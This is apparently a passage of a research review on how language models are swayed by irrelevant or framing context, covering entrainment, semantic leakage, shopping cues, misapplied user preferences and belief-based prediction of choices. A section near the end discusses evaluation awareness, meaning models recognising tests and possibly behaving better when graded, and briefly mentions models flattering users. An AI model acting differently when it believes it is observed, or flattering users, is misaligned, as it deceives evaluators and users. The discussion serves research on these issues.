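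Niu and colleagues tested falsehoods about a different subject from the question, such as "The capital city of Germany is Moscow" before a question about Nigeria, and found that these distracted models more than true statements did. Knowing Nigeria's capital doesn't help a model recognize that falsehood, so the resistance that Kukreja and colleagues measured may not extend to it.

### From logits to answers

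A change in a logit doesn't always change the model's answer. After a random word had appeared, the right answer's average lead over that word was 5.54 in the smallest Cerebras-GPT model (odds of about 250 to 1) and 8.24 in the largest (about 3,800 to 1). The random word reduces the larger model's lead by more, but that lead was much bigger to begin with, so the larger model is still less likely to answer with the random word. It is therefore misleading to summarize the result as the larger model being "twice as prone to copying". In the experiment on capital cities, the right answer likewise stayed in first place while the distractor rose to 38th.

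With false statements, scale did change which answer the models favored. The smallest model favored the false answer by 5.53 logits on average, while the largest favored the right one by 1.03, or odds of nearly 3 to 1. The fourfold fall in the shift somewhat overstates the improvement, because larger models already gave the false answer a higher logit before seeing the statement (6.19, against 3.65 in the smallest). This higher starting point accounts for about a third of the fall.

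Kukreja and colleagues call their contexts "semantic" and "non-semantic", but "Dolphins are mammals" is a meaningful sentence that is irrelevant to the question. Its distractor, "mammals", is also the wrong kind of word, since it couldn't be a capital city, whereas "Paris" and "Munich" could. The four conditions can't separate the effects of meaning, relevance and kind of word, because the related and counterfactual contexts have all three. Putting the word "Paris" alone before the question about Germany would help, since it is the right kind of word but makes no statement. Niu and colleagues show that the single word "Asia" distracted Llama-3.1-8B from a question about Greece's continent, but they didn't repeat this test across a range of model sizes.

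### Irrelevant context in larger and tuned models

The Cerebras-GPT and Pythia models are small by current standards and had no instruction tuning. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, tested 20 models from four newer families, with up to 72 billion parameters. They measured how much more likely, per token, a model is to reply with a whole sentence after that sentence has appeared in the prompt. For statements of opinion, the gain fell from 3.91 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 3.35 in the 32-billion-parameter one. It also fell with size for true statements about a similar case, which agrees with Kukreja and colleagues, but contrary to their findings, it rose slightly for false statements.

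The difference in measures may explain the conflict. A whole-sentence score for "Tokyo is part of France" averages over words such as "is part of", while Kukreja and colleagues scored only the false word. A sentence's log-probability also can't rise above zero, so a larger model, which already assigns ordinary sentences higher probability, has less room for a gain. This limit could produce some of the decline for opinions and true statements.

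Liu and Chu also recorded the models' answers. In untuned Llama-3.1-8B, a true statement about a similar case cut accuracy from 79.4% to 44.7%, so distraction can change answers. The instruction-tuned version's accuracy fell only from 79.2% to 73.0%. Across three model families and several kinds of context, tuning reduced the average drop in accuracy by 40% to 70%.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested much stronger models on text with nothing to copy. They put 10,000 tokens of made-up words, such as a random string of five letters, before exam questions. Each model answered each question 20 times with this text and 20 times without it, and the researchers subtracted the change that chance alone would produce. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, the average accuracy of GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning differed by only 0.3 points between the two conditions.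 But its chance of getting a given question right moved by 2.4 points on average, and fell by 10 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. The corresponding drops were 26.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 47.3 for Mistral Large 3.

Copying can't be the whole explanation, because the made-up words were not answers to anything. The harm did not follow from the questions themselves either, since the questions affected in one model had no correlation with those affected in another, although each model's own pattern was fairly repeatable. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step cut the loss on its worst tenth from 19.7 to 6.4 points. Reasoning also helped GPT-5.4, but going from medium to high effort did not reduce that loss further.

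Post-training made this kind of instability worse. On an easier test, the worst-tenth loss rose from 13.7 points in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B to 21.3 in the tuned version, and from 24.5 to 40.7 in Gemma 4 12B. Liu and Chu found that tuning helps, but their contexts, unlike these, contained a wrong answer the model could repeat. Tuning may make a model less likely to repeat a nearby statement without making its other answers steadier.

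Context lowers scores more when it resembles the question. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added one of three things to questions from 11 tests: a random document, an unrelated chat, or a misleading passage written to suit the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell by 9.0%, 19.6% and 38.3% respectively. The most striking drop was 80.6%, for a distilled 8-billion-parameter model, but much of it comes from using the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down. On one test of tool use, the model's score fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. An ordinary average of its 11 scores would still have fallen by about 45%.

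The closest thing to a size comparison in that study is between two Qwen3 reasoning models, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 30 billion. The larger model lost less when the added text was a random document (15.2% against 22.6%) or an unrelated chat (16.1% against 20.4%). The gap was smaller with the misleading passages, where the larger model lost 40.5% and the smaller one 43.9%. If scale strengthened copying of irrelevant text and filtering of relevant text, the larger model's advantage should have been greatest on the misleading passages. However, the larger model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so this is a poor test of size.

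Other results don't settle the direction either:

- *PHRBench* (2026) reports that the accuracy lost to false, invented context doubled, to 8.0%, between the 1.5- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The larger model also had many more right answers to lose.
- In *QMFOL* (2026), which adds unneeded rules to logic puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort lost less than most other models. About 600 tokens of filler had little effect on average, so the rules did the harm and not the extra length.
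- *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) also used unneeded rules. Qwen3.5-9B still answered everything correctly with 128 of them, while the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 scored 65% with 64.

Training data can matter as much as size. Irrelevant documents lowered the factual scores of the model described in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) by 30% to 40%. After its developers trained it on questions accompanied by such documents, the loss fell to 10%. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also found that training with strong distractors made models more robust on school mathematics, including on problems unlike those in training.

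### Semantic leakage

A model can also pick up the associations of a word without repeating it. Given "He likes yellow. He works as a", GPT-4o continued with "school bus driver". Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, call this semantic leakage. To measure it, they generated continuations with and without the first sentence of each prompt, and counted how often the continuation generated with it was closer in meaning to the concept it introduced, such as yellow. Without leakage, this would happen half the time. In 13 models it happened 61% to 86% of the time, depending on the model and the similarity measure.

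Calling a man who likes yellow a bus driver might be a reasonable guess based on his preference. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) ruled out this explanation by giving the preference to someone else, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". The preference still leaked into all nine models' answers, and in four models it leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person. In a related test, saying that someone had walked past a place or thing associated with women, such as a cosmetics store, raised the share of replies calling that person female from 14.2% to 34.8%. Averaged over male and female stereotypes, saying that the person had walked past had 73% of the effect of saying that they had shopped there or otherwise engaged with the place or thing.

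This fits poorly with the idea that scale strengthens a general filter for meaning. The mention of koalas is meaningful but has no bearing on Michael's dinner, yet it influences what the model says he eats. Liu and Chu found a similar effect on replies that had not appeared in the prompt and didn't match the question. An opinion in the prompt made other opinions more likely, and the effect grew with model size in every family, from gains of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 in the smallest models to 0.8 to 1.0 in the largest. They suggest that larger models rely less on the exact words in the context and more on its topic and style.

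Direct measurements disagree on whether leakage rises with model size. In Gonen and colleagues' untuned Llama 2 models, leakage rose from 66.8% to 71.9% between 7 and 70 billion parameters by one measure of similarity, but fell from 64.9% to 63.2% by another. Tuned Llama models consistently leaked more than untuned ones. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) reports that leakage tended to rise with size in Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters, though not with every increase in size. In *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025), larger models carried over less of a prompt's irrelevant emotional tone.

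In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) report the sharpest increase. They gave a model a secret word, told it not to hint at the word, and asked for a short story. A guesser then tried to pick which of two stories went with the word. No story contained the secret word, but one written for "violin" described a slender stringed instrument. Guessers did no better than chance on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters but were right 84% of the time at 70 billion. For Gemma 3, accuracy rose from 59% at 4 billion to 83–84% at 12 and 27 billion.

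By default in this study, the same model wrote the stories and guessed the secret. If the size comparison also worked this way, the small models may have leaked the secret as much as the large ones but been worse at spotting it. Having one strong model read all the stories would settle this. When Claude Opus 4.6 read DeepSeek V3.2's stories, it identified the secret 87% of the time, compared with 78% for DeepSeek itself.

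## Which contextual cues ought to change an answer

A model asked what Michael likes to eat shouldn't let Henry's fondness for koalas influence its answer, because the two are unrelated. If Michael himself likes koalas and the model is asked which birthday card to buy him, it should take that into account. Much of the disagreement over how sensitive models should be concerns cues between these two cases. These cues carry meaning, so their effect can't be attributed to formatting such as capitals and colons, but it isn't obvious whether that meaning is relevant to the answer.

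In *(A, f)*, the economists Salant and Rubinstein (2008) define a frame as observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but affects the choice anyway. This definition is harder to apply to an adviser than to a person choosing for herself. A shopper already knows whether she feels like spending freely, so she learns nothing when her mood is mentioned, but an adviser may learn something from the same remark. Evidence that a cue biases shoppers therefore doesn't show that an adviser should ignore it.

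A more useful test is whether the cue would change what a well-informed helper should do, given this user's goals and evidence. The helper knows the subject, but knows about the user only what the prompt reveals. Changing "Answer:" to "ANSWER:" wouldn't affect the helper's advice about the library, but the notice about repairs would. The test also limits how much a cue should matter. A faint hint about someone's taste can decide a close choice, but it shouldn't overturn a clear one. People will still disagree about what some cues show the user probably wants, but a follow-up question could often settle that.

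### Pleasure and practicality in product choices

In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) tested 12 models on cues of this disputed kind, using a set of about 140,000 product choices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described five versions of each of 100 products, from budget to luxury, without brand names. GPT 5.4 then rated the quality of each description without seeing the price. Each choice is between two neighboring versions, shown in both orders, with the question "Which option should I choose?" The better version typically costs about 2.2 times as much.

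Before the options, the user either says only that they need the product or gives one of ten cues. These form five pairs, which Sun and colleagues took from research on what leads people to shop for pleasure or for practical reasons. For a chef's knife, the pairs are roughly as follows:

| Type of cue | Suggests pleasure | Suggests practicality |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase trigger | Curious about chef's knives and considering an upgrade | Old knife has worn down, wants a solid replacement "without overpaying" |
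| Shop | A curated page with staff picks and notes on quality | A comparison page sorted by price |
| Payment source | A birthday gift card, with any unspent amount kept | A checking account, with any unspent amount kept |
| Justification | A small reward after a demanding project, "a reasonable treat" | An ordinary purchase, "a practical choice" |
| Reasoning frame | Focused on how the knife would improve cooking | Focused on completing the purchase and comparing tradeoffs |

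Every model chose the premium version more often after the pleasure cues than after the practical ones, and the average model chose it more than twice as often. The effect was largest for justification, where the treat cue raised premium choices by 248%, and smallest for payment source, where the gift card cue raised them by 36%. These increases are relative, so if the practical cue led to 20 premium choices in 100, the treat cue would lead to about 70 and the gift card cue to about 27.

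With no cue, the models' choices were on average 2.8 times closer to their choices after a pleasure cue than to their choices after a practical one. The models therefore leaned toward premium products by default, and most of the difference between the two cues' effects came from practical cues shifting choices away from those products.

Sun and colleagues also tested a theory of how such cues work in people. On this theory, a shopper first decides what kind of purchase this is, then gives more weight to the features that matter for that kind. Someone who sees a jar of jam as a luxury will care more about its quality and less about its price. To look for this in models, they varied the premium product's price in ten steps, up to double, and separately varied the quality of its description in five. They then fitted each set of answers to an equation of this form:

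leaning = *b*₁*H* + *b*₂ log *r* + *b*₃*H* log *r* + adjustments.

The leaning is the log-odds of choosing the premium product. *H* is 1 after a pleasure cue and 0 after a practical one, and *r* is either the price multiplier or the ratio of the two quality ratings. The adjustments allow for the products, the type of cue and the order of the options. The coefficient *b*₁ is the general shift toward the premium product after a pleasure cue, *b*₂ is how strongly the leaning depends on price or quality after a practical cue, and *b*₃ is how much the pleasure cue changes that dependence. The theory predicts a positive *b*₃ in both sets, so that after a pleasure cue a higher price reduces the leaning less and higher quality increases it more.

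Sun and colleagues could run this analysis on ten models, which gives 50 combinations of model and cue type. Only 26% showed both predicted changes, while 12% showed the opposite of both and 62% showed one without the other. If a coin toss decided the direction of each change, about 25% would show both, so this result hardly supports the theory. The models' choices weren't random, though, since doubling the price ratio cut premium choices by 15 percentage points on average, and doubling the quality ratio raised them by 44.

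The cues had the most effect where the model's choices were close to evenly split without them. In seven open models, the effect was largest for products that are neither clearly practical, like dish soap, nor clearly for pleasure, like watercolor paints. Part of this difference comes from measuring the effect in probabilities, since adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability from 50% to 73% but only from 95% to 98%. Sun and colleagues also measured the effect in log-odds, which removes this problem, and it was still smaller when the model strongly favored one option without a cue.

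Model size had no consistent effect on sensitivity to the cues. In Qwen 3, the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters were less sensitive than those with 4 and 8 billion. In Gemma 3, the 27-billion-parameter model was about three times as sensitive as the 4-billion one. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the two commercial frontier models, were more sensitive on average than the largest Qwen 3 model. Reasoning before answering didn't reduce sensitivity in the four Qwen 3 models, and it significantly increased sensitivity in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions.

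Either trend could be an improvement or a decline, depending on whether the cues should affect the answer. If the cues are distractions, Qwen improved with size and Gemma got worse. The reverse could be true if the cues indicate what the user wants.

### Bias or inference about the user

One can argue that responding to these cues is bias, because they leave the products and their prices unchanged. This sensitivity doesn't reliably fade in more capable models, though one might expect it to if it came from limited attention, which is how economists often explain it in people. One can also argue that the response is inference, because the user is giving the model information. Sun and colleagues suggest that models may infer a user's beliefs and preferences from context, which would explain why the frontier models were the most sensitive.

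The wording of some cues supports the second reading. The user with the worn-out knife wants to avoid overpaying, and another user is looking at a page sorted by price, although Sun and colleagues say the cues never mention price or quality. The first user has stated a goal, and advice that ignored it would be bad, so a model that changes its recommendation in response to that goal is showing semantic responsiveness.

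Describing a purchase as a treat also passes the relevance test. Someone who calls it a reasonable treat is saying that they would enjoy something nicer than usual, while someone who calls it a practical choice is saying nearly the opposite. A friend would recommend different knives in the two cases, at least when the choice was close. The large effect of this pair is therefore not a warning sign in itself, but it would be if a model recommended a knife at three times the price because the user called the purchase a small reward.

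The gift card is a weaker case. The user can spend any leftover balance later, and having the card doesn't indicate what kind of knife they need. But many gift cards work at only one shop, so the leftover balance is worth less than cash, and the user may see a birthday present as a reason to buy something enjoyable. A helper might give these points a little weight, or ask the user about them. A 36% increase in premium choices seems hard to justify on this basis, although that depends on how many of those choices were close to begin with.

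The cue most informative about the user's wishes had the largest effect and the least informative had the smallest, which fits the inference reading. But the reasoning frame, which Sun and colleagues describe as close to an instruction, had only a moderate effect. The regression results don't fit that reading neatly either. A helper who concluded that the user cared less about price should react less to a price rise, but most models didn't combine a weaker reaction to price with a stronger reaction to quality. The greater effect on close choices fits both readings, since a hint should matter most when the options are otherwise nearly equal.

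Another of their experiments is just as ambiguous. They put eight unanswered shopping questions, each with a cue, before a question about a different product with no cue. As the number of pleasure cues among the eight rose from zero to eight, premium choices rose from 49% to 74%. A helper could reasonably learn something about a customer's habits from eight earlier purchases, but the same result would appear if the mood of the earlier text had merely affected the answer.

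To help separate these explanations, researchers could state the user's goal, such as buying the cheaper knife unless the other will last twice as long, and then add the gift card. If the card still shifted the recommendation, inference about the user's wishes couldn't explain it. They could also give the card to a different shopper, as Chen and colleagues did with the koalas. Until such tests are done, inference is the better explanation for the treat, and bias is at least as likely as inference for the gift card.

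### Claims made by a seller

How much a cue changes an answer should also depend on who wrote it. A user's remark is evidence of what they want, while a remark in a product listing comes from someone trying to sell the product. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) added single sentences to the listing for one of two closely matched products, then raised that product's price until models chose it only half the time. The price premium measures how much the added sentence influences the models' choice.

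At equal prices, six kinds of added sentence seemed equally powerful, because models chose the product at least 95% of the time with each of them. But the price premiums needed to offset their effects ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. This difference matters for the relevance test because even a weak reason can settle a choice between two otherwise identical pairs of headphones. Recommending the praised pair nearly every time is therefore compatible with good judgment when prices are equal, but recommending it at a price 21% higher requires a much better reason.

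Some of the sentences could justify a different answer. That over 10,000 customers chose a product is some evidence of its quality, if the claim is true. But one of the largest premiums came from describing one product with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". These state the same fact, so a helper should pay nothing extra for the first. Buecheler and colleagues caution that a premium doesn't in itself show irrational bias, because most of their sentences mix information with presentation, but this pair differs only in presentation. Their fullest results come from GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

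*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) cites experiments in which models were much more sensitive than people to simple nudges. Whether this difference is a fault depends on whether the nudge carried information and how much information the model already had. An assistant serving a new customer has less information about what the customer wants than the customer does, so an informative hint can reasonably affect its answer more.

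### Preferences that apply only some of the time

If models shift their answers because they infer what users want, they should also be able to tell when a known preference doesn't apply. Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested this in *PairPref*. They gave eight recent models a situation, a request and 16 remembered facts about a user, including the preference being tested. Each of the 1,227 items paired the same preference with two situations, one where it should guide the answer and one where it shouldn't.

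When choosing among four ready-made replies, most models distinguished the two kinds of situation fairly well. Claude Opus 5 picked the preference-based reply in 76.4% of the situations that called for it and 11.5% of those that didn't. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 71.2% and 14.7%. Grok 4.6 did much worse. It picked that reply in 75.1% of the situations that called for it, but also in 57.4% of those that didn't.

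The results changed when the models wrote their own answers. They used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs. Both answers suited their situations in only 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs. In one example, a user who drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee is at a market with just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 correctly chose the urn from the ready-made replies, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and go to another shop.

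Lu and colleagues count that answer as a failure, but a friend who knew how strongly the user felt might give the same answer. Two people who checked a sample of 200 pairs almost always agreed on when the preference applied, though that doesn't mean they would have rejected every answer that used it. The scoring also excludes pairs in which a model gave one recommendation for each of two possibilities, which is sometimes the most helpful reply. These objections probably don't account for a success rate below 20%, but they make the exact figures less meaningful. A stricter instruction about when to use a preference raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 17.9% to 26.8%, which is still low.

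*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) avoids many borderline cases by using formal messages. Models wrote to people such as tax agents and bank loan officers on behalf of users who liked jokes, emojis or bold text. People had labeled which preferences suited which message. Gemini 3 Pro applied 88.7% of the suitable preferences but also 86.5% of the unsuitable ones, including a joking tone in formal letters. GPT-5.2 applied 87.3% of the suitable preferences and 41.0% of the unsuitable ones.

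A model can follow preferences well without applying them everywhere. Yoon and colleagues conclude that models which follow preferences more also misapply them more, but much of that pattern comes from the two models that applied the fewest suitable preferences, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.3 70B. The four commercial-scale models at the top of their table all applied 87% to 89% of the suitable preferences, yet their misapplication rates ranged from 41% to 86%. Turning on reasoning raised both rates in the two model families they tested. Telling Gemini 3 Pro to leave out unsuitable preferences cut its misapplication rate to 12.8% and lowered its rate of applying suitable ones by only 3.8 points. Much of the problem was therefore its default behavior, not an inability to tell the two kinds apart.

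Users like personalized answers less when a model personalizes too aggressively. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people preferred answers that drew on stored information about them 43.3% of the time when the instructions called for cautious personalization, 38.7% with ordinary instructions and 34.6% with aggressive ones.

These results weaken the charitable interpretation of the product choices. A model that brings up a coffee preference when the user can't afford the coffee may also give too much weight to a gift card. An answer should depend on whether a cue applies, as well as on what it means.

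### Signs that a prompt is a test

The gap between understanding a cue and acting on it appropriately is widest when the cue suggests that someone is testing the model. The cue may be in the format, such as lettered answer options, or in the context, such as a request that makes little sense except as a test of the model's ability.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported that larger models distinguish tests from ordinary use more strongly. They studied 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They used questions such as whether the model knew it was being evaluated, each with one answer that acknowledged a test and one that didn't. For each layer of a model (one stage of its processing), they computed the average difference in internal activity between the two kinds of answer. They then checked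 how well this difference separated test prompts from ordinary ones in a set of 400, using a measure called AUROC, which is 0.5 for no separation and 1 for perfect separation.

The distance from 0.5 rose with model size, and the paper describes the trend as a power law that could forecast the awareness of future models. But it uses only each model's best layer, and larger models usually have more layers, so they have more chances of a high score by luck. The main analysis also leaves out the Qwen models, which didn't follow the trend, because of unusual patterns and concerns that they had seen test data in training. The paper names only ten models in the four remaining families.

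In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) used much the same method on more sizes per family and found no general scaling law. In Qwen 2.5, the best layer's AUROC was 0.71 at 0.5 billion parameters, 0.79 at 3 billion, 0.69 at 7 billion and 0.73 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell from 0.76 at 2 billion to 0.59 at 27 billion. When asked directly whether prompts came from tests, the smallest Gemma 2 was right 77% of the time and the largest 51%. Two checks gave no sign that the Qwen models had memorized these prompts.

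The signal peaked in late layers in most of the smaller Qwen and Gemma models and in earlier layers in the largest. Manek suggests that small models may rely on surface cues and large ones on the context of the whole prompt. An early peak could equally mean the reverse, because a model's first layers have done little to combine information from different words. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, the peak seems to be at the first layer, where a measure averaged over the prompt is close to a tally of the prompt's individual words.

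A wider survey also found only a weak effect of model size. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 37 open models could tell test conversations from real ones. AUROC rose by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters, while instruction tuning raised it by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. Turning on reasoning made no reliable difference. The best model reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people.

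### Format, context and the size of the model

Any of these results could come from format, because test questions usually have a recognizable one. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated format from purpose by rewriting ordinary user requests as exam-style questions and including conversational prompts taken from a test. A detector trained in the usual way on the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B had learned to recognize layout, labeling 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests and none of the conversational test prompts. A detector trained on all four combinations of format and purpose mislabeled only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and correctly labeled all of the conversational test prompts.

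The improved detector shows that the model's activity contains information about more than format, but that information may not be a sense of being tested. All the conversational test prompts came from one dataset, so the detector may have learned that dataset's style. When Nayan and colleagues gave models the same four combinations, the best AUROC fell to 0.622, and the AUROC for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which is close to chance.

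Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked whether the balance between format and context changes as models grow. They had six models of about 1 to 14 billion parameters classify prompts as tests or real use and explain each choice. They used 200 prompts from a standard dataset on this question and another 200 that mixed school mathematics problems with real chats. Llama-3.3-70B then sorted the explanations by main reason, and agreed with human labels 93% of the time.

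| Model | Artificial content | Formatting | Recognized benchmark | Inferred purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 52.5% | 43.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.5% | 35.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.5% | 33.5% | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 51.5% | 38.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 32.0% | 28.0% | 17.5% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 39.0% | 30.5% | 5.5% | 10.5% |

(The rows don't add up to 100% because some explanations fitted none of these categories.)

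The larger models cited a prompt's apparent purpose more often, but the title overstates the shift. Formatting and artificial content, such as a city called Exampleville, still made up at least 60% of every model's reasons. Between the 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, formatting barely declined as a reason, and nearly all of the change came from a drop in artificial content, which arguably already counts as context. Recognition of a known benchmark made up almost half of what replaced it, and that may involve memory more than understanding.

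Singh and Chaudhary also estimated how much each token pushed the two Phi-3 models toward the answer "Evaluation". The most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total influence in Phi-3 Mini and about 45% in Phi-3 Medium, so the larger model was drawing on more of the prompt. It may have been making greater use of context, or it may have been adding up many small clues from the wording.

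Their main evidence depends on the models' explanations, which may not match what produced the answers. The instructions also called for "specific structural or semantic evidence", and a small model may find it easier to point at lettered options than to explain why a request seems pointless. Noticing a test when asked is also different from noticing one unprompted. The study included no model above 14 billion parameters, so it can't show what frontier models rely on.

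Even if the shift is real and continues in larger models, it would not be a shift toward better answers, because knowing that a prompt is a test rarely changes what a helper should do. An equation has the same solution in an exam as at home, and a user who needs honest advice needs it whether or not anyone is grading it. But if a developer says that a system is a copy and that its emails go nowhere, an assistant can reasonably send a trial message that it would otherwise hold back. Calling a situation hypothetical can similarly change what an assistant should do, but it doesn't justify flattering the user, as many models did in the ARENA tests.

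Better test detection could even make a model's behavior harder to judge. If a model behaved better in tests but identified them by their format, it would also behave better whenever a student pasted in a multiple-choice question. Identifying tests by context would make such mistakes less common, so the good behavior would be confined more closely to tests.

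## Predicting a model from its inferred beliefs and the stated payoffs

An invented model shows how much a predictor would gain if models do move from form to meaning as they grow. It answers each prompt yes or no, and

log-odds of yes = (meaning weight × *m*) + (format weight × *f*).

Here *m* is +1 if the facts in the prompt favor yes and −1 if they favor no, while *f* is +1 for one format and −1 for another. The four combinations are equally common. Log-odds of *x* correspond to a probability of 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*)), so log-odds of 2 mean an 88.1% chance of yes. The table gives the chance of yes for two sets of weights, with the log-odds in brackets.

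| Facts | Format | Weights 0.5 and 1.5 | Weights 3 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = +1 | *f* = +1 | 88.1% (2.0) | 96.1% (3.2) |
| *m* = +1 | *f* = −1 | 26.9% (−1.0) | 94.3% (2.8) |
| *m* = −1 | *f* = +1 | 73.1% (1.0) | 5.7% (−2.8) |
| *m* = −1 | *f* = −1 | 11.9% (−2.0) | 3.9% (−3.2) |

With the first set of weights, a predictor who knows only that *m* is +1 and guesses yes will be right about 57% of the time, the average of 88.1% and 26.9% for the two formats. A predictor who knows only that *f* is +1 will be right 81% of the time (the average of 88.1% and 73.1%). With the second set of weights, the accuracy is 95% for a predictor who knows only *m* (the average of 96.1% and 94.3%) and 51% for one who knows only *f* (the average of 96.1% and 5.7%). If the known value is −1 instead, the predictor guesses no and is right equally often.

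Only part of the rise from 57% to 95% comes from the shift toward meaning. Swapping the first pair of weights, to 1.5 for meaning and 0.5 for format, would raise the success rate of predictions based on *m* alone to 81%. The rest occurs because the second model's choices are less random. A real model could likewise become easier to predict from meaning partly because its choices had become less random.

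In a decision under uncertainty, the relevant meaning of a prompt is how likely the evidence makes some event and the payoff of each outcome. A prompt can state the payoffs outright, but it is harder for a predictor to find out what probability the model assigns to the event. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, estimate this probability from the model's answers to other questions about the same case.

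### Sixteen questions about each case

They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, each case is a patient's profile, with details such as age, weight and smoking status, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, each case is a partial transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players with hidden roles try to work out who the werewolves are, and the unknown is whether a particular player is one. In the third, each case describes two versions of a survey experiment, and the unknown is which version produced the higher average response.

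Each model answered 16 separate questions about each case, and wrote out its reasoning before every answer. Three questions ask how likely the event is, one as a number, one on a five-point scale and one as a choice of five ranges. Another asks for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve ask for a decision given a probability threshold, a bet or the costs of two kinds of error.

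Smolin and Wilder then test whether one number per case can account for all 16 answers. This latent belief, *z*, stands for how likely the model acts as if the event is, and it need not correspond to anything inside the model. For each yes-or-no decision *j*, they assume that

log-odds of acting = *a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ log(*z* / (1 − *z*)).

Each question has its own constants *a*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ, which are the same for every case. Because *b*ⱼ has to be positive, a higher belief always makes the model more likely to act. The model's threshold is the belief at which it acts half the time, where the log-odds of *z* equal −*a*ⱼ/*b*ⱼ. A larger *b*ⱼ makes the model switch more sharply around that point. With a threshold of one third and a belief of 40%, a model acts 57% of the time if *b*ⱼ is 1 and 95% of the time if *b*ⱼ is 10. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses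 a similar formula for whether a model declines to answer, based on its confidence and the difficulty of the question.

Smolin and Wilder fix the scale of *z* by treating the model's stated probability as a noisy measurement that equals *z* on average. A latent belief of 0.4 therefore means that the model would typically report about 40%.

### How well one number predicts the answers

They estimated the constants on most of the cases and set aside a fifth for testing. For each test case, they inferred *z* from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the three answers. Their main measure is how often the prediction correctly orders two cases that the model answered differently. Guessing would score 0.5.

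The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower. The score measures only how well the predictions order the cases, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that the method predicts 90% of choices. But unlike a flip rate, it doesn't reward a model for always giving the same answer.

Adding a second latent number for each case to the formula didn't improve the predictions, and neither did using a more flexible curve. This is evidence that no other disposition, such as a caution that varies from patient to patient, has much influence on the answers.

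Smolin and Wilder ranked the models by a general capability index, so the trend isn't evidence about parameter count. The nine models come from six developers, and only Gemma 3 appears in several known sizes. The weaker models' choices were also noisier at any given belief, so some of the trend may reflect the same difference in decisiveness that separates the two invented models. Smolin and Wilder also kept only the cases in which all 16 answers were readable, which left 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. If that model was more erratic on the dropped cases, the remaining cases make it look more predictable than it is.

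A more important qualification is that the predictor has a separate constant for each question, so it can learn from examples that a model is, say, reluctant to bet. It could therefore predict well in the main test even if framing had large effects, as long as those effects were the same in every case.

A stricter test removes this allowance. For decisions with stated conditions, Smolin and Wilder replaced the separate constants with two shared ones:

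log-odds of acting = α + β [log-odds of *z* − log-odds of *τ*ⱼ],

where *τ*ⱼ is the threshold that the stated payoffs imply. They estimated α and β on two framings and predicted choices in the third, then did the same with domains, and finally with an unseen framing in an unseen domain. For the most capable models the predictions stayed accurate in all three tests. They ranked choices almost perfectly and explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. For weaker models they were much less accurate than in the main test, so a predictor of those models needs to have seen how they handle the particular framing.

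The test across framings is easier than it sounds, because the main version infers *z* from the model's other decisions, including those with the same payoffs in another framing. If a model decides consistently across framings, one of these decisions is nearly enough to predict the next. But Smolin and Wilder got similar results when they inferred *z* from only the three answers about likelihood, except that this version explained less of the variation when Werewolf was the unseen domain.

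### What one stated probability captures

Predicting a model's answer to one question from its answers to 15 others takes many queries. For the best models, a single stated probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance above chance. For example, if the full set of answers scored 0.90 and chance was 0.50, the stated probability alone would score at least 0.86. In weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer substitute for the full set.

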